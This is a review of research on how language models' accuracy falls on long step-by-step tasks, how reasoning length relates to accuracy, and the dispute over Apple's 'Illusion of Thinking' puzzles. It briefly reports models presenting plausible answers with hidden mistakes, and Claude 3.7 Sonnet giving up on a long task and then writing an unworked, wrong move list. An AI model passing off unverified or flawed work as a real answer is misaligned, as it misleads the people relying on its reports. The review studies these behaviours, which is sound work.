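It does describe some results well. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) fitted *p*ᴺ to five older models on tasks of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials at each length. On one task, tracking seven variables as their values changed, the best fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was *p* = 0.987. This predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%.

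The fit was worse on a task that involved rotating and rearranging a 3×3 grid. Claude's fitted *p* of 0.929 predicts 48% accuracy at 10 steps and 2.5% at 50, but it scored 25% and 10%, so its accuracy fell faster than predicted at first and then more slowly. Mistakes also didn't always lead to a wrong answer, since 14.5% of the correct answers across the benchmark came after a wrong intermediate step.

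### Running sums over many turns

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a procedure when they don't have to plan it or know any facts. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If *alarm* is 88 and *coach* is −31, the totals are 88 and then 57.

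The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with more than 4 billion parameters got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. That result corresponds to a constant *p* of about 0.955, well below the model's first-turn accuracy. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, though nearly all of them could do a single step. When Sinha and colleagues tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, accuracy stayed near perfect over many turns. The errors came from having to look up a number while also keeping a running total.

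Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, meaning how often the model updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

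When the earlier replies were all correct, the largest models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies rose, even in large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of errors with more errors.

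*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out a limitation of this experiment. Nothing outside the conversation records the total, so a wrong total is both a record of a mistake and the starting point for the next step. A model that sees a wrong total could add to it or recompute the right one from all the words so far.

If a model never recovers from mistakes, self-conditioning also can't explain why its exact-match accuracy falls, because an item fails at the first mistake and self-conditioning starts only afterwards. Exact-match accuracy then depends on how often the model errs when all its earlier answers are correct. For the smaller models, that rate was higher at turn 100 than at the start.

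Switching on written reasoning greatly changed the results for Qwen3 models, which then did equally well at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a model without reasoning. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because they made mistakes while checking and used up the space for the conversation.

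Sinha and colleagues also put many words into one prompt and asked only for the final total. They then looked for the most words a model could handle while still being right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,900. Since the required output is always a single number, these results show how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning rather than the length of the answer.

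Mohsenvand's addition test is the best comparison for long answers from newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol failed one of 20 sums of 1,000 digits, which would mean one mistake in about 20,000 digits, though an estimate from a single failure is very rough.

### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli derive an accuracy curve that stays flat at first and then drops more steeply than *p*ᴺ. They start from the premise that attention never picks out the relevant tokens perfectly, so each irrelevant token adds a little noise to the internal numbers that determine the next token. The model still produces the right token as long as the noise is too small to make another token the better match. A longer text adds more noise, eventually enough to change a token.

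To turn this into a formula, they make four assumptions:

- On a given task, the model behaves like a small transformer whose settings differ slightly from those of a perfect one. The same small transformer describes it at every length.
- The model produces a wrong token exactly when the size of the internal error exceeds a threshold, *τ*.
- The largest error in an answer has *q* independent components. Each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *v*.
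- The variance grows with the length *c* of the task, as *v* = *σ*²*c*^(2*α*), where *σ*² is its value at length 1. They set *α* to 1.

The value of *α* depends on how the errors from different tokens combine. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the variance grows in proportion to *c* (*α* = ½). If the errors all push in the same direction, it grows in proportion to *c*² (*α* = 1). Raju and Netrapalli expect the second case when the tokens are similar, as digits are, and the model makes poor use of their positions.

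An answer is correct if the squares of the *q* components add up to less than *τ*². With *α* = 1, the probability of this is

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2).

Here γ(*s*, *y*) is the integral of *t*^(*s*−1) *e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *y*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so *a* lies between 0 and 1. The formula has two adjustable parameters, *r* and *q*. The noise rate *r* equals *qσ*²/*τ*², and a larger *r* makes accuracy fall sooner. Raju and Netrapalli interpret *q* as roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one.

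When *q* = 2, accuracy simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), because γ(1, *y*) = 1 − *e*^(−*y*) and Γ(1) = 1. With *r* = 0.0001, *rc*² is 0.25 at length 50, 1 at length 100 and 4 at length 200. The table compares the resulting accuracies with an independent-error curve that has the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Threshold formula (%) | Independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98 | 80 |
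| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 22 | 40 |
| 400 | 6 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The threshold curve is higher up to length 100 and lower for the next several hundred steps. Beyond about 1,000 it is higher again, because its tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential. At large lengths *y* is close to zero, so *e*^(−*t*) is close to 1 throughout the integral and γ(*s*, *y*) is approximately *y*^*s*/*s*. Substituting *s* = *q*/2 and *y* = *q*/(2*rc*²) makes accuracy proportional to (1/*c*²)^(*q*/2) = *c*^(−*q*). With *q* = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by four, as in the last two rows.

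The paper's main text gives a different exponent, −2*αq*, which would divide accuracy by sixteen. The expansion in its appendix gives −*αq*, which agrees with the formula. The difference has little practical effect, because it is hard to distinguish 1% from 0.25% with 200 prompts per length.

### Eight tasks and one clear failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were:

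- reversing a list
- applying a chain of small multiplications and additions
- choosing the elements of a list that have the largest sum without any two being neighbours
- listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of varying length

The formula fit most of the measured curves closely. One exception was Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, which was lower than the formula predicted.

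In the Tower of Hanoi task, the model had to give the first *c* moves for ten disks. Raju and Netrapalli labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not work, and put a complete method in the prompt. To find the disk for move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order, which determines where it goes.

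Accuracy still fell steeply. Based on the fitted values of *r* and *q*, it drops to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro, all far short of the 1,023 moves in the full solution. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this drop, like the one in dynamic programming, to accumulated errors rather than a collapse of reasoning.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. They tested this with a prompt that prescribes every operation: split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add the pairs and move the carries along. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. The result supports their explanation, but it also means the formula applies only when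 a model uses the same method at every length, which an experimenter can't assume.

The fits are close, but the fitted parameters are hard to interpret. If *q* counted plausible wrong tokens, it should be larger for decimal addition, where each place has nine possible wrong digits, than for binary addition, where each has one. But *q* was between 5 and 10 for binary addition, and for ordinary decimal addition it was 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek-R1. Tokens in the written reasoning may complicate the count.

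The fits also can't determine how the noise builds up, because *α* = ½ matched the data as well as *α* = 1 on average over all tasks and models. Raju and Netrapalli preferred 1 because it gave smaller values of *q*.

### Nineteen curves that fall too fast

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Hou and colleagues who wrote *WMIP*, tested the independent-error law more directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. In their simplest task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, going back to A after the last. They used alphabets of 4, 9, 13 and 26 letters. The other tasks were addition and multiplying Pauli strings, which are sequences of symbols from quantum mechanics. To multiply Pauli strings, the model combines each pair of symbols according to a small table and keeps track of one factor for the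 whole string.

Five models from 2025 were tested without tools, though not every model on every task, which gave 19 curves of accuracy against length. Possible formulas for these curves were compared using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The independent-error law scored at least 35 points worse than a competing formula on every curve, and a difference of 10 is normally enough to reject a formula. In each case, accuracy stayed high for longer than the law predicts and then fell faster.

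The 50% lengths ranged from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition.

| 50% length | Replacing letters (13-letter alphabet) | Adding (digits in each number) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 167 | – |

Replacing letters is logically simpler than addition, because each letter can be replaced independently and there is no carrying. Yet all four models that did both tasks could handle longer sums than strings. They were probably trained on far more addition, and a string of random letters also provides few cues for tracking position.

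These lengths depend heavily on the set-up. Hou and colleagues put ten problems into each prompt, so a model working on 100-letter strings had to produce 1,000 letters in one reply. They also left out replies they couldn't read as answers, which made up as much as 9% for some models and were mostly at the longer lengths. Counting those replies as wrong would change the 50% lengths by at most 5%. The choice of prompt may matter more. Raju and Netrapalli's fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a 50% length of about 20 digits for ordinary addition, a quarter of the 79 in the table.

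Hou and colleagues' own formula is accuracy = exp(−*bNg*^(*N*−1)), where *b* is a basic error rate and *g* is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra letter or digit. When *g* = 1, this reduces to the independent-error law. The fitted values of *g* ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, but even such small increases compound over dozens or hundreds of steps.

Three other formulas fit about as well: one in which the error rate rises linearly with length, one in which it rises as a power of the length, and a logistic curve. The power formula scored best on 14 of the 19 curves, Hou and colleagues' formula on three, and the logistic curve on two. All four gave similar 50% lengths, typically within 6% of one another, so the 50% length is much more certain than the choice of formula.

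The steepness of a curve can also be measured without choosing a formula. Hou and colleagues took the difference between the lengths at which accuracy was 80% and 20%, and divided it by the length at which accuracy was 50%. This ratio is always 2.0 if errors are independent, and 1.1 under the threshold formula with *q* = 2. Across the 19 curves it ranged from 0.61 to 1.55, and it varied more than chance would explain.

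Hou and colleagues also tried splitting the task, which should not help if errors are independent. If each half succeeds with probability *p*^(*N*/2), both succeed with probability *p*ᴺ, the same as before. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in two pieces, its 50% length rose from about 80 to 136, and with three pieces it rose to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 50% length rose from 39 to 71 and then 77 when the overall factor didn't count. When it did count, Flash made so many mistakes recombining the pieces that most of the gain disappeared.

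*LEAD* (2026) finds that giving the model each step in isolation improves reliability more than truncating the context does, so the benefit of isolation may not come only from having less text in view.

### What a good fit shows about the cause

A mixture of easy and hard items, each with a constant error rate, can't explain a curve that falls faster than the independent-error law. Such a mixture makes accuracy fall more slowly than the law predicts. Suppose *p* is 0.99 for half of the items and 0.9 for the rest. Average accuracy is then 63% at 10 steps and 31% at 50, whereas a single *p* chosen to match the 10-step figure would predict only 10% at 50. The error rate seems to fall with length because nearly all the hard items have already failed, leaving mostly easy ones. The same thing may have happened in Chapra and colleagues' grid task, where Claude's accuracy levelled off.

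It is even harder to infer what happens during a task from a curve that falls slowly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a common type of success curve, if it falls slowly enough, can come from error rates that fall, stay constant or rise as a task goes on. This contradicts several analyses, including a later one by Ord, which inferred from such curves that agents' error rates decline.

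Zhao shows that repeated runs can help. If a model solves the same items every time, the items differ in difficulty; if its successes are scattered, chance plays a larger part. For five leading models in an earlier public dataset from the research group METR, repeated runs suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths. This is difficult with real programming jobs but easy with a generator that can stop a story or a sum at any point.

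For the steep curves, the error rate must rise with length, which could happen for several reasons. Noise may build up in attention, or the model may switch to a less careful method when a problem looks long. A token limit produces the sharpest drop, because every answer that needs more tokens than the limit fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its limit of 8,192 visible tokens may have caused part of the decline on its longest items, and it has no record of how often each model reached the limit.

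Accuracy can also drop suddenly when the answer hardly grows. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a string, so the correct answer was always a single number. Claude Fable 5 was almost always correct for up to 317 items and almost always wrong soon after that. A typical model's accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% when the string grew by only a tenth of the length the model could reliably count. That is about 0.1 on Hou and colleagues' measure of steepness, and far steeper than any of their 19 curves. A longer input is evidently enough to make accuracy collapse. Neither *p*ᴺ nor the threshold formula with *q* = 2 comes close to fitting this drop.

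Changing the task and measuring accuracy gives better evidence about the cause than fitting curves. Splitting the Pauli strings improved accuracy, so the error rate depends on length, but any cause that grows with length would produce that result. Raju and Netrapalli's polynomial prompt supports their account more specifically, because labelling the digits should help if the model attends to the wrong ones.

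In Hou and colleagues' letter task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length was 12 letters with the four-letter alphabet, and 17, 21 and 19 letters with alphabets of 9, 13 and 26. This fits the idea that similar tokens interfere with one another, since a small alphabet makes the letters in a string harder to tell apart. But a small alphabet also produces more repeated letters, which a tokenizer may merge into a single token, and that would make the model lose track of its position for a different reason.

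## Does more written reasoning help on harder items?

Letting a model write more reasoning usually helps on puzzles it can partly solve, and makes little difference on puzzles that are very easy or far beyond it. Hard puzzles lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore tend to follow longer reasoning, which is why many studies seem to show that more reasoning hurts.

### Three comparisons

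Researchers compare reasoning lengths in three ways:

- They give the same model a larger token budget and see whether its score on the same items rises.
- They collect several attempts at one item and check whether the longer attempts are right more often than the shorter ones.
- They compare easier items with harder ones and see how reasoning length and accuracy change.

Only the change of budget tests directly whether extra reasoning helps. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy puzzle and 100 at a hard one, and extra reasoning improves its chances on both:

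| | Short attempts correct | Long attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | 81 of 90 (90%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Hard puzzle | 2 of 10 (20%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Both together | 83 of 100 (83%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Long attempts do better than short ones on each puzzle but much worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox that arises because most long attempts are at the hard puzzle.

Item difficulty may explain part of a pattern described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in which accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls. For example, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of mathematics problems by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% among answers of below-average length and was 44.4% in the longest tenth, which probably contained many of the hardest problems. *ThinknCheck* (2026)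 found a similar curve for a small fact-checking model and warns that length is not the cause, since longer reasoning goes with harder items.

Comparing attempts at the same item removes differences in difficulty, but an attempt's length can still depend on how well it is going. A model that finds the key deduction early can stop early, while one that makes a mistake may go on for pages trying to repair it.

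### Larger budgets for the same model

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that changes how much they write before answering. Waugh ran GPT-5.2 at five settings on the 300 puzzles of *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, with one response per puzzle:

| Effort | Puzzles solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| Low | 7 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 28 | 9.3 |
| High | 62 | 20.7 |
| Highest | 81 | 27.0 |

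The last step added 19 puzzles even though many requests at the highest setting failed.

The gains run out sooner on easier puzzles. In the maze tests of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. In the hardest group, it solved 13 of 16 at both low and medium effort. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same three settings, including all 16 of the hardest at medium effort. Claude models solved between two and six mazes at every setting, so more reasoning did little to help them.

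Scores can also be lower at higher effort settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 could check its moves but had extended thinking off, it solved 9 of Waugh's 30 puzzles at its default effort and 7 at maximum. Each puzzle was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Reasoning length and puzzle size

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, measured how reasoning grows with the size of a puzzle called Tents. The solver places one tent for each tree, directly beside it. Tents may not touch each other, even diagonally, and numbers at the edges give the count for each row and column. This is the 4×4 example from their prompt, with T for a tree:

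```
      1 1 0 1
  2   . . T .
  0   . T . .
  0   T . . .
  1   . . . .
```

The top row needs two tents. None can go in the third column, and the top-left cell has no tree beside it, so the tents go in the second and fourth cells. The remaining tent goes in the bottom-left corner, below its tree.

A program can solve these puzzles in time proportional to the number of cells. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also used tokens roughly in proportion to the number of cells in the puzzles they solved. No model solved a grid of more than 100 cells. High effort let o3-mini solve grids of up to 10×10, but it also used more tokens on small grids that it could solve at lower effort. Beyond about 100 cells, o3-mini's reasoning got shorter, a drop that Estermann and Wattenhofer did not see in the other models.

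The straight line includes only successful attempts, so at large sizes it leaves out the failed ones, which may have been the longest. It also may not hold for other puzzles. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning needed for logic grid puzzles may grow exponentially with their size.

Wattenhofer's group later tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four levels. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, report accuracy and average tokens:

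| Level | GPT-5 correct (%) | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 correct (%) | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8 | 4,154 | 77.1 | 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 69.5 | 10,180 | 56.2 | 29,714 |
| Normal for people | 58.1 | 17,274 | 41.0 | 43,751 |
| Hard for people | 5.7 | 19,862 | 1.0 | 61,307 |

Berdoz and colleagues interpret this as evidence of fundamental limits that more computation won't remove. The table shows that the models reasoned more on harder puzzles and still failed to solve them. But they did not vary the reasoning budget, so we don't know how either model would have done with less or more. GPT-5 used only 15% more tokens on the hard puzzles than on the normal ones, so it may have put little extra effort into them.

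They also split the reasoning of openly available models on Tents puzzles into separate claims. Longer reasoning contained more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (correlation 0.53), which would explain why extra tokens add little once a model has the answer.

### What BeyondBench shows about length

Srivastava and colleagues found the same link between difficulty and length in *BeyondBench*. OpenAI's o3 averaged 857 tokens on the easy tasks, 2,892 on the medium ones and 5,585 on the hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 97.3% to 82.3% to 61.8%.

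The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that "thinking" models fail to improve reasoning in any meaningful way. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B scored 60.8%, against 58.6% for the ordinary version. However, the thinking version wrote less, averaging 4,453 tokens against 6,851, so comparing the two can't show the effect of extra reasoning.

Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a better comparison. The reasoning version used about ten times as many tokens as the ordinary one. It was more accurate on the medium tasks (61% against 38%) and the hard tasks (36% against 28%), but less accurate on the easy ones (72% against 79%). The two versions were also trained differently, so the extra tokens may not be the only cause of these differences.

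Srivastava and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.12) between the number of tokens and accuracy, which they see as further evidence that longer reasoning doesn't help. But the correlation is across different models, and a weak model can write at length. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 8,461 tokens and scored 32.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 2,000 and scored 76.0%.

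*BeyondBench* varied the reasoning budget within each model. On the hard tasks, weak models gained 24 to 44 percentage points, while the already capable o3 gained less than 4. This is the paper's most direct evidence on whether extra reasoning helps, and it contradicts the general conclusion.

In an analysis of failed attempts, 87.6% of reasoning models' self-corrections introduced new errors, which suggests one way that long reasoning goes wrong. But the sample contained only failures, so it left out every correction that led to a right answer.

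### When longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find cases where more reasoning hurts performance. They varied the reasoning budget and also ranked five attempts at each question by length.

In one task, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. As the reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and its written reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable. Claude's decline is good evidence that extra reasoning can hurt, although the researchers set the budget partly through words such as "think harder", and the actual length followed the request only loosely.

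On questions with five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest attempts and 30% for its longest. Accuracy did not drop like this when the researchers varied the model's reasoning budget. For this model, long reasoning was probably more a result of confusion than a cause of it.

Logic grid puzzles, from 5×5 to 8×8, gave similar results. With larger reasoning budgets, at least three of nine models improved, and five had results too noisy to show a trend. o3 improved on the largest puzzles, but these were also the only ones without irrelevant clues. However, when Gema and colleagues ranked attempts at the same puzzle by length, the longer ones were less accurate for Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the shortest attempts, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tried every arrangement and questioned correct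 deductions.

Whether length matters depends on how hard the item is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared attempts of different lengths at the same questions. Accuracy was high at almost every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in a typical correct attempt, or slightly shorter. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), which made 16 attempts at each question and also allowed for differences between questions, found that accuracy was more closely related to the share of steps that failed than to length.

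### Models of late 2026

Larger reasoning budgets still raise average scores. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in which raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. The model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens at the higher setting.

The benefit still varies between models, and the models that use more tokens are not reliably the stronger ones. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Four of the models were tested at every effort setting, and raising the effort helped only some of them. At medium effort, models that used more tokens generally scored lower (correlation −0.75). GPT-6 Astra had the highest score and used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the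 tasks.

Neither source repeats Gema and colleagues' counting task or the Tents experiment, so the newest models may be less easily distracted than Claude Opus 4 was, or may be able to solve much larger grids.

### Teaching a model to stop

If an item is far too hard for a model, long reasoning wastes tokens and may end in a convincing wrong answer. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, call this futile reasoning. They studied it with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 10 and 25 can make 125 as (3 + 10/5) × 25.

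Models from 2025 almost never gave up on Countdown unless the prompt encouraged them to, even with eight numbers. In 57% to 68% of futile attempts, depending on the level, the model presented a plausible solution with a hidden mistake, such as using a number twice. In another 30% to 40%, it endlessly proposed new combinations. In the rest, it got stuck repeating itself. Confident attempts at items the model couldn't reliably solve took two to three times as many tokens as giving up.

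Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages models to answer rather than give up, because giving up earns no more than a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues' method, CaRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. Models rarely give up on their own, so this reward has few examples of giving up to reinforce. The researchers therefore copy each failed attempt, replace its final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model tried, and add the copy to the training data with a reward of 0.

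They trained Qwen3-14B on Countdown alone and then tested it on Sudoku too:

| Qwen3-14B | Correct (%) | Gave up (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, before | 63.3 | 7.9 | 28.9 |
| Countdown, after | 67.3 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku, before | 50.8 | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Sudoku, after | 44.9 | 38.9 | 16.3 |

Wrong answers almost disappeared on Countdown and fell by about half on Sudoku, but the model also solved fewer Sudokus. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, Sudoku accuracy barely changed. A simpler method trained the models on examples of correct answers and of giving up. Both models then gave up on more than 90% of the Sudokus and solved none.

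When a model should stop reasoning depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Guan and colleagues count an item as beyond a model if the model solves it in no more than half of its attempts. By that standard, a model that solves an item 40% of the time should give up on it, even though extra reasoning can help most on partly solvable items. When a program can check the answer, another attempt may be worth the extra tokens.

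### Recording answers that never arrive

A score that counts everything except a correct answer as wrong mixes several kinds of failure. An evaluator who wants to study reasoning should record separately whether the model:

- gave a complete answer that was wrong
- gave an answer that the checker couldn't read
- said that it couldn't solve the problem
- described a method or wrote part of a long answer, but declined to write the rest
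- reached the token limit before finishing
- returned nothing because the request failed

Only the first is clear evidence of a mistake in the solution. If a model declines to write out a thousand moves, the evaluator can ask for a few moves from the middle to see whether it can apply its method. If a reply reached the token limit, the model needs another run with a higher limit. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples of endless attempts, the text stops at 32,000 tokens, so nobody knows whether the model would have found an answer.

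Leaving unfinished replies out of the score creates a different bias, because they are more common on hard items. Reporting a range is safer. At the highest effort, GPT-5.2 solved 27% of Waugh's puzzles and 35% of the requests failed, so its score would have been between 27% and 62% if every request had finished.

Token limits can also distort comparisons of length. Replies that reach the limit are among the longest, so counting them as wrong makes long reasoning look less accurate than it is. Gema and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens and estimated that an 8×8 logic puzzle needs about 6,400, but their estimate assumes the model never backtracks.

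Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid the problem by shrinking any item that they expect to use more than 85% of a model's limit. They also flag replies that come close to the limit. Shrinking items is fairer to models with low limits, but it can give them easier items, so scores are comparable only at sizes that all the models attempted.

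## Does accuracy collapse on long puzzles show a failure of reasoning?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models could solve small versions of four puzzles but failed almost completely on somewhat larger ones. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning. Critics blamed the length of the answers, the way the researchers marked them, and some puzzles that had no solution. The models did fail, but most later evidence suggests they had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

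### Apple's experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they suspected contamination in mathematics tests. The models they compared did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better. They chose four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the size is the number of disks.
- Checker Jumping starts with *n* red checkers, an empty cell and *n* blue checkers in a row. The colours have to change places. Checkers only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution has (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
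- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini. Each model gave 25 responses per puzzle at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per response and no tools. A simulator checked each move and rejected any answer with an illegal one, but it didn't require the shortest solution.

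Shojaee and colleagues describe three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even when the ordinary models could use as many tokens in total, over repeated attempts, as the reasoning models.

The number of moves at which a model failed varied widely between puzzles. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. A score out of 25 responses would be a multiple of 4%, so the number of responses must have varied.

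Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was clearest for o3-mini, whose reasoning also got shorter on the largest Tents puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues also checked every solution that Claude tried in its written reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it never found one and often stuck with an early mistake.

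### Were the answers too long to write out?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply, and Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke and said it was full of errors. In an essay quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire" that turned out to look like many serious submissions. Some of the paper's arguments are still good.

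The first version of Lawsen's paper assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves after every move. That would use up the limit of 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. The corrected version assumes a single list with 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks fit within the limit at 40,950 tokens, but 13 disks exceed it at 81,910. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before this limit.

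Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a November 2025 revision of the paper. They write that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023, perhaps 1,000 tokens into the answer. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt also told models to include complete lists of moves in their reasoning, and two such lists wouldn't fit.

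Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models chose to stop. In one response shared on social media, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and saw something similar. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task took too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then write a wrong list of moves without working through it.

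Chan's observation weakens Apple's reply, since an early wrong move could come from a model that had already stopped doing the task properly. It also gives a simple explanation for the shorter reasoning on large puzzles, which Chan calls "evidence of good judgment" in remarks quoted by The Decoder. But it doesn't explain the errors with seven and eight disks, where accuracy was already falling.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. So neither the token limit nor a tendency to avoid writing long lists can fully explain the collapse.

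They conclude that larger puzzles are inherently harder for the model, but the failures may simply come from errors, which still add up when the model gives only a few moves at a time. At 99.5% accuracy per move, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle in only 28% of runs. Their prompts, slightly changed from Apple's, also included no method, so the model had to work out its next moves starting from the middle of the puzzle.

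In another version, two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves. Performance was worse, with failures starting at four disks. The copies seldom broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting any closer to the solution. This looks more like the lack of a plan than a slip in a known procedure.

### The puzzles with no solution

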